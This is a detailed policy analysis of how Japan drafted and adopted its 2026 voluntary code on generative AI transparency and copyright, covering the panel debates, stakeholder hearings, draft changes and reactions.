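A novelist who can get a model to reproduce several pages of her book has little need for the developer to confirm that the model was trained on the text, though she still won't know which copy was used. She learns very little from a failed attempt. An illustrator who posted one drawing on a small website is less likely to succeed, because models tend to memorise material that appears many times in their training data.

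### "A model is not a database"

AI companies, including Google, have argued that they can't answer questions about individual URLs because of how models store information. At the April hearing, BSA argued that nobody could trace an output to a single URL, because the model doesn't keep the original data. Two days later, JEITA, a trade association for Japan's electronics and IT industries, made much the same argument, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026).

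A request under Principle 2 is about the training data, so the developer would look for the page's address in its own files. It couldn't tell from the model itself whether the page was used, unless the model had memorised passages from it.

Atsushi Okada, a member of the expert panel, asked BSA whether answering was truly impossible or depended on the case. BSA repeated its point about the model but didn't address whether companies store the data somewhere else. BSA had also argued that any single URL has very little influence on a model's output. This is probably true of most pages, but a page with no noticeable influence can still be in the dataset.

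ABEJA made a better case by explaining what records developers keep. Its representative, Furukawa, told the panel on 23 April that a developer typically gives its crawler a newspaper's home page and the crawler follows the links from there. The developer has a list of home pages but no list of articles. As far as he knew, ordinary crawlers did not automatically log every address they downloaded from. A company could write a program to do so, but it would also have to link each address to its content and record what it later threw away, often half of the material. He expected high storage costs and a system that might be too slow to use.

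Some of these difficulties are smaller than they sound. A crawler can store each page's address and content together, as Common Crawl does in its archives. If each document keeps its address through to the final dataset, as in FineWeb, the developer can tell which pages survived without a separate log of deletions. The addresses also take up little space. At 100 bytes each, 3.2 billion addresses need about 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Dataset builders already handle addresses in bulk. *Chitrakshara* (2026), a paper on a dataset for Indian languages, reports processing the metadata for 230 million URLs in under 24 hours.

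Staff costs are a more serious problem for a small company. Someone has to build the system, account for different spellings of the same web address, search several versions of the dataset and check the answer before a lawyer relies on it. A developer that has trained ten models from overlapping datasets may have to repeat the search for each model.

When another panel member, Ueno, asked about pages that companies had already crawled, Furukawa said that without logs the answer could only be "unknown". One comment in the public consultation asked the drafters to state that companies could give that answer. Under the Cabinet Office's August draft, a company counts as having explained itself if it shows, with the necessary grounds, that disclosure is technically impossible. A developer that has no records could reasonably rely on this, but it would be a poor excuse for one that has records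 and says the answer can't be recovered from the model, or for one that continues to crawl without keeping records.

The drafters' typical example is a request about only the website's domain, which is also narrower than the kind of request ABEJA objected to. Okada asked whether a company could at least confirm that it had pointed its crawler at a particular site, even if it might not have copied every page. Furukawa agreed that this was technically possible, but said trade secrets and the work of assessing each request would still be a problem. ABEJA nevertheless declined such requests in October, saying it doesn't hold the URLs it crawled.

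Even a developer with good records may object that answering would reveal confidential information. BSA argues that details such as lists of URLs go beyond what transparency requires, and a list could show competitors which sources a developer values. Confirming or denying the use of one illustrator's website reveals almost nothing, but a competitor that got answers about 10,000 well-chosen domains could reconstruct much of the list. A company can guard against this with the limits on requests that the code allows, without refusing everybody.

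## How was the code drafted, and what changed on the way?

The secretariat drafted the code between the autumn of 2025 and August 2026, and an expert panel commented on the drafts. The secretariat exempted more companies and sharply reduced what rights holders can ask, but it kept all 17 matters in Principle 1. Most of the changes helped AI companies. The change that hurt rights holders most came before the public consultation began.

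### The panel's first round

The panel first met on 4 October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and had held seven meetings by the following April. Its hearings included one on 7 November 2023 with Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and the newspaper publishers' association, according to the minutes, and Microsoft asked the secretariat not to publish its slides. The panel agreed on a list of issues at the end of 2023 and discussed a draft of its interim report on 22 April 2024.

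In the interim report, the panel examined how existing intellectual property laws apply to generative AI. It also argued that law, technology and contracts should complement each other. For example, a developer can install a filter to block infringing output, or pay a publisher for well-organised data even where copyright law would let it copy the articles for free. The panel then did not meet for eighteen months.

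It had thirteen members when it met again on 24 October 2025, including Watanabe, the chair. Ueno, Okumura, Tamura and Takenaka are legal scholars, as is Nakahara Taro, a civil law professor at the University of Tokyo, who joined that day. Fukui and Atsushi Okada (岡田淳, also romanised as Jun Okada) are practising lawyers. Okazaki develops language models at the Institute of Science Tokyo, Shin works with AI in the games industry, and Sadoshima is a manga editor. The other two, Yosuke Okada of ABEJA and Fukuda, came from companies that develop AI, so they had a direct interest in how much work the code would create.

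### Why the code is voluntary

The idea of a guideline came from the secretariat. According to the minutes, its director-general opened the October meeting by telling members that his office was already considering one as part of implementing the AI Promotion Act. He cited the government's intellectual property plan of June 2025, which described Japanese companies as slow to adopt generative AI. One reason it gave was that AI companies disclosed too little, so their customers worried about lawsuits.

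Okumura developed this argument, saying that companies will reveal as little as they can if the purpose of disclosure is to help rights holders sue, so the panel should treat disclosure mainly as a way to reassure users. This was shrewd, because it gave AI companies a commercial reason to cooperate. But it is a poor justification for Principle 2, which exists for people preparing legal action.

The panel discussed a voluntary guideline in detail on 17 November, and hardly anyone expected the largest companies to follow it. According to the official summary, which doesn't name the speakers, several members predicted that Japanese companies would comply dutifully while foreign ones ignored the guideline or used explanations to avoid following it. One member from an AI company said that if foreign rivals complied only superficially, their own company would do the same. Another noted that a company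 can even lose its stock exchange listing for neglecting a corporate governance code, and asked what an AI company would lose by ignoring the guideline.

Some members wanted to combine the guideline with law. One proposed extending to AI the duty to respect paywalls and robots.txt that Japan's copyright regulations already impose on search engines. Fukui made the same case at the next meeting, on 12 December, and Tamura agreed that it was odd for the rule to cover search but not AI. Fukui thought the government could make this change by regulation, without a new act of parliament. According to the minutes in AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2025), he also argued that companies follow a code only when it is backed by something, such as the fines that back the EU's code of practice.

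Okumura replied that the EU's fines come from its AI Act, whereas Japan's AI Promotion Act has no penalties. He thought the panel's job was to give examples of what companies should do under the Act as it stood. Takenaka opposed any fines, for economic reasons. Japan wants to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and Takenaka hoped that American AI companies would choose Japanese manufacturers as partners. Because the Japanese market is shrinking, those AI companies might stay away rather than accept strict rules. Takenaka preferred to be lenient about training and strict about infringing output.

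The director-general defended the code as a middle course between doing nothing and regulating. The government had received a great many comments about copyright infringement during an earlier consultation on AI policy, and in his personal view doing nothing was out of the question. Regulation, he said, would require something like a licensing or supervision law for the AI industry. He also argued that disclosure could win a company customers' trust as well as cost it money.

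Atsushi Okada had the best answer to the doubts about enforcement. He argued that even if some companies ignored the code, there would be a public record of which ones did, and the government could use that record if it later considered legislation. Nakahara Taro also wanted to keep legislation possible, but Takenaka did not want the code's failure to lead to it. The members supported the code but disagreed about what should follow it, and they never settled how to make foreign companies comply.

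### Two weeks in December

The secretariat presented its first draft at the meeting of 12 December. Under Principle 2 of that draft, a person preparing a lawsuit could ask for details of everything in the outline except the five matters about the model, and the company would also give its opinion on her request. In the version put to public consultation on 26 December, she could ask only the questions about web addresses and the developer's name that are still in the code.

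Under the first draft, the illustrator with the fox could have asked Asagiri what it took from its supplier Tachibana Data, which pirate sites it excluded and how long it keeps its training logs. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) had also included a newspaper example. If a publisher's paywalled article turned up in an AI answer, the publisher could ask for the names of the crawlers and whether they respected paywalls and robots.txt. The secretariat removed this example in the same fortnight, so the public never got to comment on the stronger version.

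The secretariat doesn't seem to have given a public reason for the cut, but members had criticised the stronger version on 12 December. Atsushi Okada said that a company in a dispute decides case by case what to reveal to its opponent, so few companies would promise details in advance. Okumura feared that start-ups without lawyers would disclose things haphazardly and make disputes worse. He wanted companies to be able to refuse anyone who might sue them. The secretariat partly met this request by adding that a company facing legal proceedings may take its litigation strategy into account.

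Okada also found a way to avoid the conditions in Principle 2. An artist could use the image generator until it produced something like her drawing, then ask as a user under Principle 3, which did not yet require a pledge. The consultation draft closed this gap by making users promise to keep to their stated purpose and not to use the answer in legal proceedings.

Other changes that month were smaller:

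- The first draft suggested limits of five items per request and one request per person per week. Okada objected that a rights holder with six works wasn't necessarily abusing the system, and that a company might treat anything within the limits as legitimate. The secretariat took the numbers out.
- Okazaki noted that a great deal of AI, such as software for financial risk analysis, never uses a crawler. The secretariat limited the code to generative AI.
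- Okumura pointed out that no technology can reduce infringing output to zero, and the secretariat added "as far as possible" to the measure on filters.

### Consultation and hearings

The consultation ran until 26 January 2026 and received 2,161 comments. Some people sent several comments, and the Cabinet Office counted each one separately, so there were fewer commenters than comments. Ninety-nine companies and other organisations took part. The secretariat summarised the main opinions without saying how many people held each.

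The panel then held two hearings. On 21 April it heard from the newspaper association, the anti-piracy group CODA, the software association BSA and the Japan Intellectual Property Association, according to the Cabinet Secretariat. Two days later it heard from book and magazine publishers, commercial broadcasters, the record industry, the electronics association JEITA and a group that had submitted a joint opinion. The Secretariat's minutes of the second hearing list JEITA's paper as available only to panel members.

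The panel did not meet again until 18 August. The secretariat rewrote the draft in the meantime, apparently after much private negotiation, since several members thanked it in August for a difficult job of coordination. It is therefore often impossible to tell who asked for a particular change.

### From the December text to the August text

The table compares the Cabinet Office's consultation draft with the text of 18 August. The middle column gives the reasons for the changes, taken either from the text or from what an official told the panel that day, according to the Cabinet Office minutes.

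| Change | Secretariat's reason | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose clause no longer cites the EU's AI Act | Comments had compared the two, and the code is only soft law, so the reference could mislead people | AI companies, slightly |
| New exemptions cover contractors, researchers and low-risk systems for one industry, and a wider one covers systems built on private data | For low-risk systems, needs it had heard about; none given for the others | AI companies, especially those that serve other businesses |
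| The code calls itself not legally binding, and each principle repeats that it does not force companies to reveal trade secrets or security information | To make clear that the protection applies to all three principles | AI companies |
| Companies update their disclosures every year "as a rule" | The code is not binding | AI companies |
| Principle 2 covers only disputes about creative content and programs | To make clear that it concerns intellectual property | AI companies |
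| Footnotes rule out asking whether the crawler's targets included the work itself | To clarify what people can ask | AI companies |
| A company that shows that disclosure is technically impossible has explained itself | None given | AI companies |
| Nobody should immediately criticise a company just for leaving out some items | To encourage orderly dialogue | AI companies |
| The open-source exception is gone | Many businesses and rights holders doubted it | Rights holders |
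| The outline includes data used for retrieval | None given | Rights holders, especially news publishers |
| The code does not limit other legal procedures | To make this clear | Rights holders, slightly |
| The government no longer suggests incentives for companies | None given | Small companies that can't comply |

All 17 matters stayed on the list after the reference to the EU's AI Act was deleted. In November, several members had asked for a Japanese code that companies would satisfy automatically by following the EU's rules. The secretariat didn't promise that, but it added a sentence to Principle 1 expressing hope for internationally consistent efforts on transparency. International companies could cite that sentence when they ask for changes later.

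Read literally, the August wording protects less confidential information than the December wording. In December, the drafters said that companies would not be compelled to disclose information belonging to them, "including but not limited to" trade secrets. In August, they mentioned only trade secrets and information about safety or security. BSA still welcomed the change, presumably because companies could now cite a named category under each principle. Takenaka told the panel that the new wording addressed the concerns of JEITA and the Japan Intellectual Property Association.

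The open-source exception would have let companies that train models using open-source software name the software and give details of its licence when they found it hard either to disclose something or to explain why not. One commenter warned that a company could retrain an open model on its own data and then use the exception to avoid disclosure. Another complained from the business side that the exception was too limited to save companies much work. Shin had praised it in December as a help to start-ups, so its deletion probably hurt some small companies. Companies that adapt someone else's model for a whole industry got a different concession, since they are now responsible only for what they add.

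One commenter asked for the code to accept both technical constraints and excessive workload as valid reasons. The drafters included only technical constraints in the clause on technical impossibility, and an official told the panel that cost alone would hardly be enough. The drafters also added a sentence, useful to a company that wants to refuse most requests, saying that Principles 2 and 3 are not yet complete and that some companies may be unable to do certain things because of the services they run.

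The new limit on Principle 2 affects people who are not artists. Under the December text, anyone taking legal action over any right or legally protected interest could ask about training data, so someone whose medical history had appeared on a web page could have asked whether that page was included. The August text refers to films, novels, games and other content, including text and images in general. A lawyer might still argue that this wording covers a privacy complaint, but the secretariat clearly didn't intend it to.

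One of the smaller edits narrowed the pledge under Principle 3 in the Japanese text. The English translation has the broader ban found in the December draft, so the translator may have worked from that older text.

The secretariat dropped a passage in which the December draft expressed the hope that the government would assess companies' disclosures and reward good ones through its programmes. The official who presented the changes did not mention this. Fukuda had wanted similar incentives, such as credit in public procurement, because a ten-person start-up might need two people just to handle requests. But one commenter worried that small companies would lose out when the government chose whom to support. In August, Yosuke Okada asked the government not to let the code become an obstacle in public tenders or stock exchange listings. Dropping the passage avoided that problem, but it also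 removed the only concrete reward the secretariat had offered for compliance.

The drafters also strengthened the provision on revising the code, a change that could matter more in the long run. In December they said only that they would revise the code if necessary, in view of companies' responses and international developments. In August they said they would also consider how well the code works in practice, and promised "appropriate" action that could go beyond revising it. This leaves room for legislation, as Nakahara Taro had wanted.

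### Approval and adoption

Eight of the thirteen members attended the meeting on 18 August, which lasted one hour instead of the planned two. Fukui, the strongest advocate of legal duties, was absent. In December, Yosuke Okada had said that companies would find it quite hard to follow the draft as written. At the August meeting, he thanked the secretariat for a very positive result that AI companies could follow more easily. His response is good evidence that the changes favoured those companies.

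Most of the remaining objections were about wording. Tamura asked why the drafters defined "program" but not "computer game" or "animation". An official said the definition came from a 2004 law on promoting creative content. The definition requires a program to produce a result, but Tamura thought that copying a faulty program could also infringe someone's rights. Okumura noticed that two matching passages under Principles 2 and 3 were laid out differently, which the official admitted was an oversight.

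Watanabe proposed that the panel approve the general direction and leave the corrections to him and the secretariat, and nobody objected. Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* reported the same day that the panel had "broadly approved" the plan, but its headline implied that disclosure would be compulsory. The director-general said he would publish the code during the summer and was considering applying it in autumn, depending on how ready everyone was. The government adopted it a week later, on 25 August, and the first companies filed on 26 October.

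## What do creators and AI companies say about it?

Associations of rights holders wanted the government to adopt the code quickly, although most thought it was too weak. Most associations of AI companies could accept some kind of published outline, but they wanted to delete or narrow the individual questions under Principles 2 and 3. Both sides feared that conscientious Japanese companies would comply with the code while large foreign ones ignored it.

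Creators and AI companies overlap. BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also describes its members as copyright owners because they write software. The Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA) tried to combine the views of AI companies, AI users and content businesses. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's minutes, the "joint opinion" that the expert panel heard on 23 April 2026 came from eleven AI start-ups, represented by Furukawa of ABEJA.

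### The dispute over Sora 2

CODA, the anti-piracy association, began its evidence on 21 April with its dispute with OpenAI over the video generator Sora 2. In autumn 2025, Japanese companies including Sony's anime business Aniplex and the games publisher Bandai Namco had demanded through CODA that OpenAI stop training Sora 2 on their works without permission, the games site Automaton reported. CODA's representative, Goto, told the panel that CODA had been in talks with OpenAI ever since. He compared the situation to a Little League team playing a major-league club, and said he expected that the club would soon not even turn up for the game.

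CODA argued that Article 30-4 doesn't cover training if one purpose of the training is to let people enjoy the original works. Ueno, a copyright scholar on the panel, pointed out that Japanese law might not apply at all if a foreign company had trained its model abroad. CODA replied that it had also consulted Japanese lawyers, who thought that fair use, the American exception, wouldn't cover the training either because the result was hardly transformative. American courts will decide that question, and they won't give much weight to the opinion of Japanese lawyers.

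CODA had also tested image or video generators, though it didn't say which ones. Its staff couldn't produce Doraemon, a famous Japanese cartoon robot cat, by typing his name, but they could produce him as often as they liked by wording the prompt differently. Blocking a character's name may therefore do little to keep the character out of the results.

OpenAI did not speak at the hearings, but BSA did. In its January comments, BSA had argued that when an output resembles an existing work, the cause is probably common features that recur across the training data, such as famous characters, rather than that particular work. Tamura, another legal scholar on the panel, accepted that a single picture contributes very little, but said that a model trained on many pictures tagged "Doraemon" relies heavily on those pictures taken together. He was right, and BSA's own explanation is close to his point,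 since a character can recur in the training data only if the developer collected many pictures of it.

The code would not have helped much in this dispute. Doraemon's owners can show similarity by putting two pictures side by side, and nobody would believe the resemblance was a coincidence. They want OpenAI to stop, which a list of web addresses would not achieve. The questions under Principle 2 are more useful to an artist whose work is obscure enough that coincidence is a plausible defence.

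### Can a voluntary code work?

Some individual creators wanted penalties. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the public comments, one person proposed that a company that gave an inadequate explanation should be barred from offering its service until it gave a better one. Another thought that even a thorough explanation of why a company didn't follow a principle would not guarantee what was in the dataset.

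The associations were more patient. In its written opinion, CODA asked for effective use of the code first, rather than legislation or penalties. The newspaper association wanted the government to press foreign companies to comply, and to move quickly to legislation if they didn't improve. The record industry also saw legal duties as a possible next step. The newspapers' slides list statements they had made about AI since May 2023, and they seem to have preferred having a weak code now to waiting indefinitely for a strong law.

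AI companies replied that the code was voluntary only in name. BSA pointed to the public list of companies that accept the code, and to the draft's suggestion that the government might reward them. CCIA (2026) warned that companies could hardly depart from the principles without harming their reputation or business. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby, asked the government in its *Submission of Comments on the Cabinet Office’s Draft “Principles and Code”* (2026) to accept existing documents, such as corporate governance reports, in place of a new format. In its full comments, it noted that Glass Lewis, an American firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, had begun to look at companies' AI governance. A company that declined to disclose something might therefore seem insincere to investors, even if it owed a customer confidentiality.

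The code can put too much pressure on some companies and too little on others. A Japanese software firm that sells to banks will probably face pressure from them to appear on the list. A foreign company whose chatbot is already popular with the Japanese public has much less to lose by ignoring it. The newspaper association said that it would be wrong for honest companies to lose out in this way. When its staff talked to AI companies, they found that some had never heard of Japan's 2024 copyright guidance and that others, mostly foreign, weren't sure whether Japanese law applied to them. The government can reduce ignorance by publicising the code, but that won't persuade companies that know about it and aren't interested.

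Companies disagreed about whether the government should reward compliance. The Japan Association of New Economy wanted it to favour complying companies in public procurement or give them a certification mark, so that small firms would benefit from complying. The newspapers suggested making compliance a condition of government subsidies. BSA opposed any link with procurement. It argued that the code had no clear basis in Japanese law, so using it to choose suppliers could conflict with Japan's commitments under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement. The secretariat later dropped the passage on rewards.

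### How much detail should companies publish?

The record industry made the most ambitious demands. Its international federation, IFPI, wanted companies to disclose information about each recording they had used, where and when they had obtained it, and who was responsible. The Recording Industry Association of Japan, which presented IFPI's views, also wanted companies to explain how they kept records of their training data and for how long.

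Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the panel, asked whether AI companies abroad really disclosed so much. The Japanese association answered that some very large internet companies did, but it preferred not to name them. It added that the music industry had both partnerships and disputes with such companies. A company may well tell a business partner which songs it has used, but that doesn't prove it would tell the public.

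Furukawa instead questioned whether the outline would be useful to ordinary readers. He asked how many of them could tell a Transformer, the drafters' sample answer on architecture, from an LSTM, an older type of neural network. He couldn't think of anything they would learn about the protection of intellectual property from either answer. The Japan Association of New Economy went further, arguing that the draft made companies explain things for the sake of explaining. It said creators want to know whether a company has used their work, and want the company to prevent infringing output, and that a description of the model's internal design helps with neither.

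This is a good criticism of Principle 1, and it is consistent with what creators say they want. But it is an argument for telling creators more about the works in the dataset, and the association that made it also wanted companies to be free to refuse questions about individual web addresses. The association wanted to delete crawler names from the outline too, although these are among the few items a website owner can use.

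One commenter in the consultation objected to disclosing crawler names because website owners could find out who had collected which data from their sites, and might publish that information. The newspapers wanted the names so that they could find this out. They said hidden names made it hard to block crawlers and collect evidence. Ueno noted that the names of search engines' crawlers were usually public already, and asked whether that had caused the problem the commenter described. BSA said it was still checking with its members what they could disclose.

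The argument about robots.txt was more balanced. The Japan Association of New Economy said that website owners use the file to manage the load on their servers, and that it was never meant to protect copyright. It added that a blanket rule could stop a household budgeting app from fetching a customer's data from other sites at the customer's own request. The newspapers replied that they do use robots.txt to keep AI crawlers out, and that they had found cases where companies ignored it or got the articles through another firm. Tamura worried that every website could invent its own instructions, because the draft referred to machine-readable instructions in general. He suggested limiting the measure to standardised ones. BSA reported that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, was working on a clearer signal for refusing AI training, and BSA didn't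 want Japan to get ahead of that work.

Broadcasters cared more about the measures against harmful output. After an earthquake in western Japan, television stations and the prefecture had to warn the public about a fake video of a huge crack in the Tottori sand dunes. Broadcasters therefore supported watermarks and C2PA as protection against false news as well as infringement. They also wanted AI companies to describe their filters in detail and remove infringing videos from any platforms they ran. BSA supported efforts to show where content came from, but wanted companies to do only what was "reasonably practicable" because no standard was widespread yet.

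### Questions about individual works

The electronics industry association JEITA, BSA and the start-ups argued that rights holders could already get evidence through the courts. The newspapers replied that most of the work comes before anyone goes to court. The Yomiuri, Asahi and Nikkei had put a lot of time and staff into collecting and analysing evidence before they sued Perplexity, and they suspected many other AI companies that they hadn't fully investigated. Answers under the code would help them decide which cases to pursue.

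Book publishers made the same argument on behalf of individual authors, who have less money. They rejected the claim that Principles 2 and 3 were unnecessary because there had been few serious disputes. They said lawsuits were rare because going to court was too great a burden for these authors, many of whom had given up.

Furukawa had a more fundamental objection to Principle 2. In many kinds of dispute, one side holds most of the evidence, and he asked why copyright owners in AI cases should get a special way to obtain it when people with claims about their lives or health do not. He added that people all over the world were already suing AI companies without such disclosure. The publishers' account of authors who give up is a reasonable answer to his second point, but nobody at the hearing really answered the first. A voluntary procedure for one group arguably takes nothing from the others,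 but that doesn't explain why the government began with copyright.

BSA argued that courts should decide whether an output infringes without looking at the training data at all. It said they should instead consider how similar the output is to the work, who generated it, how and with what intention, and whether there is evidence of independent creation. Okumura, another copyright scholar on the panel, replied that nobody can finally decide whether an output infringes without knowing what went into the system. BSA repeated that tracing the input was technically impossible and pointless. But as Japan's copyright guidance explains the law, independent creation, which BSA itself listed, can depend on whether the model was trained on the work.

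Tamura doubted that Principle 3 was useful, since Japanese courts usually infer reliance when two works are very similar. As a compromise on Principle 2, he thought a rough answer might be enough, such as that a company had collected data from the web in general or had collected nothing after a certain date. Furukawa said such answers were possible, apart from the problem of trade secrets. JEITA rejected both principles even if rough answers were allowed, because companies would still have to set up a contact point and publish information for each model.

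The companies also didn't want to judge who was entitled to an answer. CCIA complained that AI companies, instead of courts, would have to assess whether people merely considering a lawsuit had legitimate claims. Furukawa said that many start-ups had no one with the legal training to decide whether a person owned a copyright. Tamura asked whether a company could just turn away people who were obviously not the owners. Furukawa thought a serious company had to be more careful, because accepting one person as the owner would imply that somebody else was not. This seems overcautious, since a company that confirms it crawled a website hasn't decided who owns the pictures on it.

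The rights holders wanted to be able to request more from AI companies. CODA and the newspapers wanted companies to check for the work itself, and IFPI wanted rights holders to be able to obtain complete records of the training data. IFPI also objected to fees, limits on the number of requests, and the rule that companies only have to provide information they can easily access and check.

Principle 3 received less support. Furukawa said that a user who noticed a close resemblance would just not use the picture, and several comments agreed. Others considered the principle a useful way for honest users to avoid infringement. One commenter objected to making users promise not to use the answer in legal proceedings, even if it revealed pirated works, leaked documents or child sexual abuse material in the dataset. The commenter argued that the companies' wish to avoid helping people sue them doesn't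 justify silence about such material.

### Who decides what is a trade secret?

AI companies gave two good examples of how disclosure could do harm. One, from BSA, concerned cybersecurity. A security company may train a web filter on many addresses, including ones that criminals use. A criminal who could ask whether his site was in the data would learn whether the filter was likely to recognise it, and could move to another address. BSA wanted companies to answer questions about such systems only under a court order or a similarly strict condition.

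The internet providers' association, JAIPA, gave the other example. Many companies build their products on another developer's model and don't want to reveal which one. If they did, rival developers could use the information to find customers to approach. JAIPA added that it is very easy to claim to be a copyright owner, because copyright arises automatically and a 17-syllable haiku can be enough. Someone could send a request about their own haiku, learn the developer's name and sell that information to a competitor.

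This could happen, because a company that can't answer is supposed to name the model's developer. JAIPA's next scenario, in which a developer uses a supposed copyright owner to obtain a rival's technical designs, was less realistic because the draft didn't let people ask about those designs. JAIPA was right, though, to doubt that a promise not to misuse an answer would deter someone dishonest, since the drafters had set no penalty for breaking it.

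The record industry feared that companies could abuse trade secrecy and make the principles meaningless, because each company decides for itself what counts as a trade secret and nobody outside can check. The newspapers thought the draft already protected companies well enough, because people could use the answers only for a stated purpose and a company that would suffer real harm could explain why it wasn't answering. They added that companies had already harmed them by using valuable articles without permission.

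JIPA complained that the drafters' example of a trade secret, a confidential contract, was too easy, since everyone agrees that a company may withhold one. Companies needed examples where the answer is less obvious, but JIPA also had trouble identifying them. When Atsushi Okada asked which items in the outline really served transparency, JIPA said that its members had not yet settled on an answer. When Okumura asked whether even the drafters' short sample answers would cause harm, JIPA named architecture and design specifications as likely secrets. Some other commenters said that they could provide most items in as much detail as the samples.

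The secretariat largely sided with the companies here. The exemption for security information addresses most of BSA's concern about web filters, and the record industry did not get an outside check on companies' claims of secrecy.

### The cost for small companies

Furukawa described an online health food shop that adds a chatbot to answer customers' questions and then has to publish detailed information about AI. The owner asks the start-up that supplied the chatbot what to write, as do the start-up's other customers, but the start-up has no lawyer. The Japan Association of New Economy gave the example of an advertising campaign website that turns visitors' photographs into AI pictures for a limited period, and said that reviewing its disclosures every year would make little sense. It also said that online services often combine several models and replace them at short notice, so a complete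 list of models would soon be out of date.

The exemption for systems built on one client's data may now cover the shop, but the campaign website probably remains within the code.

JAIPA warned that AI companies could be flooded with requests. Internet providers already receive demands to identify people who have posted something unlawful, and some agents send these in bulk after persuading clients that they can make easy money. According to JAIPA, the demands have overwhelmed providers' legal and support departments, even though checking a log is fairly routine. It feared that a rich AI company could do the same to a young competitor by recruiting several "copyright owners" to send repeated requests. A limit on each person's requests wouldn't prevent this, because several people would be sending them.

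The newspapers answered that asking also costs money, so rights holders were unlikely to ask about everything. They hoped that more openness would lead to licensing contracts and save both sides work. Individual creators said many of them had closed or moved their social media accounts, or deleted their pictures, to keep their work out of training data. One commenter described people who generate close imitations of a particular illustrator's work to harm her reputation, which an individual can hardly hire a lawyer to fight each time. Another feared that fees would hit the weakest rights holders hardest, and asked for low fees and exemptions for individuals.

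Creators and AI companies both complained of real costs, but nobody at the hearings estimated them in yen. JIPA sensibly suggested finding out by applying only Principle 1 at first, and only to developers, then extending the code step by step. The secretariat instead applied all three principles to developers and providers from the start.

JEITA wanted the code to exempt low-risk businesses, whatever their size. It meant services that adapt a model with a customer's own data, and physical AI systems trained on data their makers have permission to use. Atsushi Okada suggested that such companies could use the code to advertise their safety. JEITA replied that they could already publish whatever they liked under the government's general AI guidelines, but that the code might force them to change their internal rules. The secretariat later added exemptions for some of these systems.

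### Would the code hurt Japan?

Nearly every industry group reminded the government of its aim to make Japan the easiest country for AI. BSA told the panel that developers go where the law is predictable. It said that if Japan became less attractive, developers would train more on English and Chinese data and less on Japanese data, and Japanese consumers would get worse products. CCIA feared that global companies would have to make special versions of their models for Japan. The Japan Association of New Economy cited parliament's resolution on the AI Promotion Act, in which parliament called on the government to avoid excessive burdens and demands for disclosure. The association preferred the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme under which companies already report on their AI. Furukawa agreed and called that scheme the truly international one.

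BSA's warning is less convincing than it first appears. The code applies to services offered in Japan wherever the developer trained the model, so a company can't avoid it by training in California. A company could leave the Japanese market, and one comment warned that people in Japan might lose access to the most advanced services. But a company can also stay and explain why it doesn't follow a principle, which is much cheaper than leaving. The concern about duplicate reports is stronger, since a company may have to describe the same model in different formats for different governments.

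Rights holders had their own view of the national interest. CODA called characters such as Doraemon a national treasure and expected films, manga and games to become a pillar of Japan's exports. It said it opposed only technical progress made without respect for creative work. The book publishers didn't mind if Japan's rules differed from other countries', because copyright laws differ too. The newspapers argued that treating foreign and domestic companies equally would also strengthen Japanese AI. When Okazaki, who develops language models, asked what else might help it, the newspapers had no concrete proposal.

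### Payment and consent

Book publishers accepted that AI has to learn from earlier works, as people do. But they said AI doesn't have people's limits of time, energy and memory, so it can absorb everything and then produce so much that people stop buying the works it learned from. If nobody paid for those works, authors couldn't afford to write new ones, and AI would have nothing new to learn from. The publishers therefore wanted developers to train under licences, and their slides proposed this as the rule for commercial AI in particular. An industry working group had begun to discuss what authors' contracts should say about AI and how publishers should supply books to AI companies.

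Commercial broadcasters depend on advertising, and a person who is satisfied with an AI system's answer doesn't visit the broadcaster's website. The broadcasters said that this threatened their funding for disaster reporting and investigations. The newspapers said they couldn't simply negotiate a price because they often didn't know which companies used their articles, and a company that could collect the articles for free had little reason to sign a contract.

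Furukawa thought these demands ignored the law. Article 30-4 already limits copyright in training, so he argued that a novel deserves no more protection at that stage than sensor readings. He compared generative AI to a photocopier. If somebody uses one to copy a protected picture, we blame that person and don't ask the manufacturer to install safeguards or publish information about copyright. BSA also wanted the government to concentrate on teaching people to use AI responsibly.

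The photocopier comparison fits quite well when a user uploads someone else's drawing and asks for another like it, but it fits CODA's tests poorly. A photocopier can't produce Doraemon unless somebody puts a picture of him on the glass, while a generator can draw him from a description because its developer trained it on pictures of him. The book publishers similarly said that AI is more than a tool and that developers should share responsibility for infringement.

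His point about Article 30-4 is harder to answer. If parliament has decided that developers may train on most works for free, the government can hardly bring back payment through a voluntary code. The publishers' economic argument may still be right, but it supports changing the Copyright Act. The secretariat took neither side. It added no duty to obtain a licence, and it refused BSA's request to state that the official interpretation of Article 30-4 had not changed.

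### Whose requests reached the final text?

The table lists some of the main requests. Other groups often supported the same ones.

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State that the code is not legally binding | BSA | Accepted |
| Protect trade secrets and security information explicitly | BSA, JIPA, Japan Association of New Economy | Accepted |
| Spare low-risk systems | JEITA, JIPA | Partly accepted, mainly for systems built for one client or one industry |
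| Remove the link with public procurement | BSA | Accepted |
| Reward companies that comply | Newspapers, Japan Association of New Economy | Rejected |
| Delete Principles 2 and 3 | BSA | Rejected |
| Have companies review their rights policy about every five years, not every year | BSA | Rejected |
| Include data that companies store for retrieval | Newspapers | Accepted for the outline |
| Check for the work itself, not just its web address | CODA, newspapers | Rejected |
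| Drop fees and limits on requests | IFPI | Rejected |
| Make licences the rule for commercial training | Book and magazine publishers | Rejected |

The companies gained more from the consultation than rights holders did. On 20 August, BSA welcomed the narrower scope but still asked the government to delete Principles 2 and 3. It also complained that nobody had explained the "necessary grounds" a company must show to be excused for technical impossibility. Rights holders gained little new, and their main success was that all three principles stayed in the code.

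### Reactions to the finished code

The harshest criticism came just before the code was adopted, when *Shimbun Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, called the rules gutted in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026). It wrote on 20 August that they strongly reflected the wishes of business and had neither legal force nor penalties. The newspaper was right about the direction of most changes, but "gutted" suggests that the government had once proposed binding rules, when the secretariat had planned a voluntary code from the beginning.

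Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan's AI code puts 'explain' to the test*, was more favourable on the day the code was adopted. She thought companies now had clearer limits on what they were expected to disclose, and the final text gave more substance to what it means to "explain".

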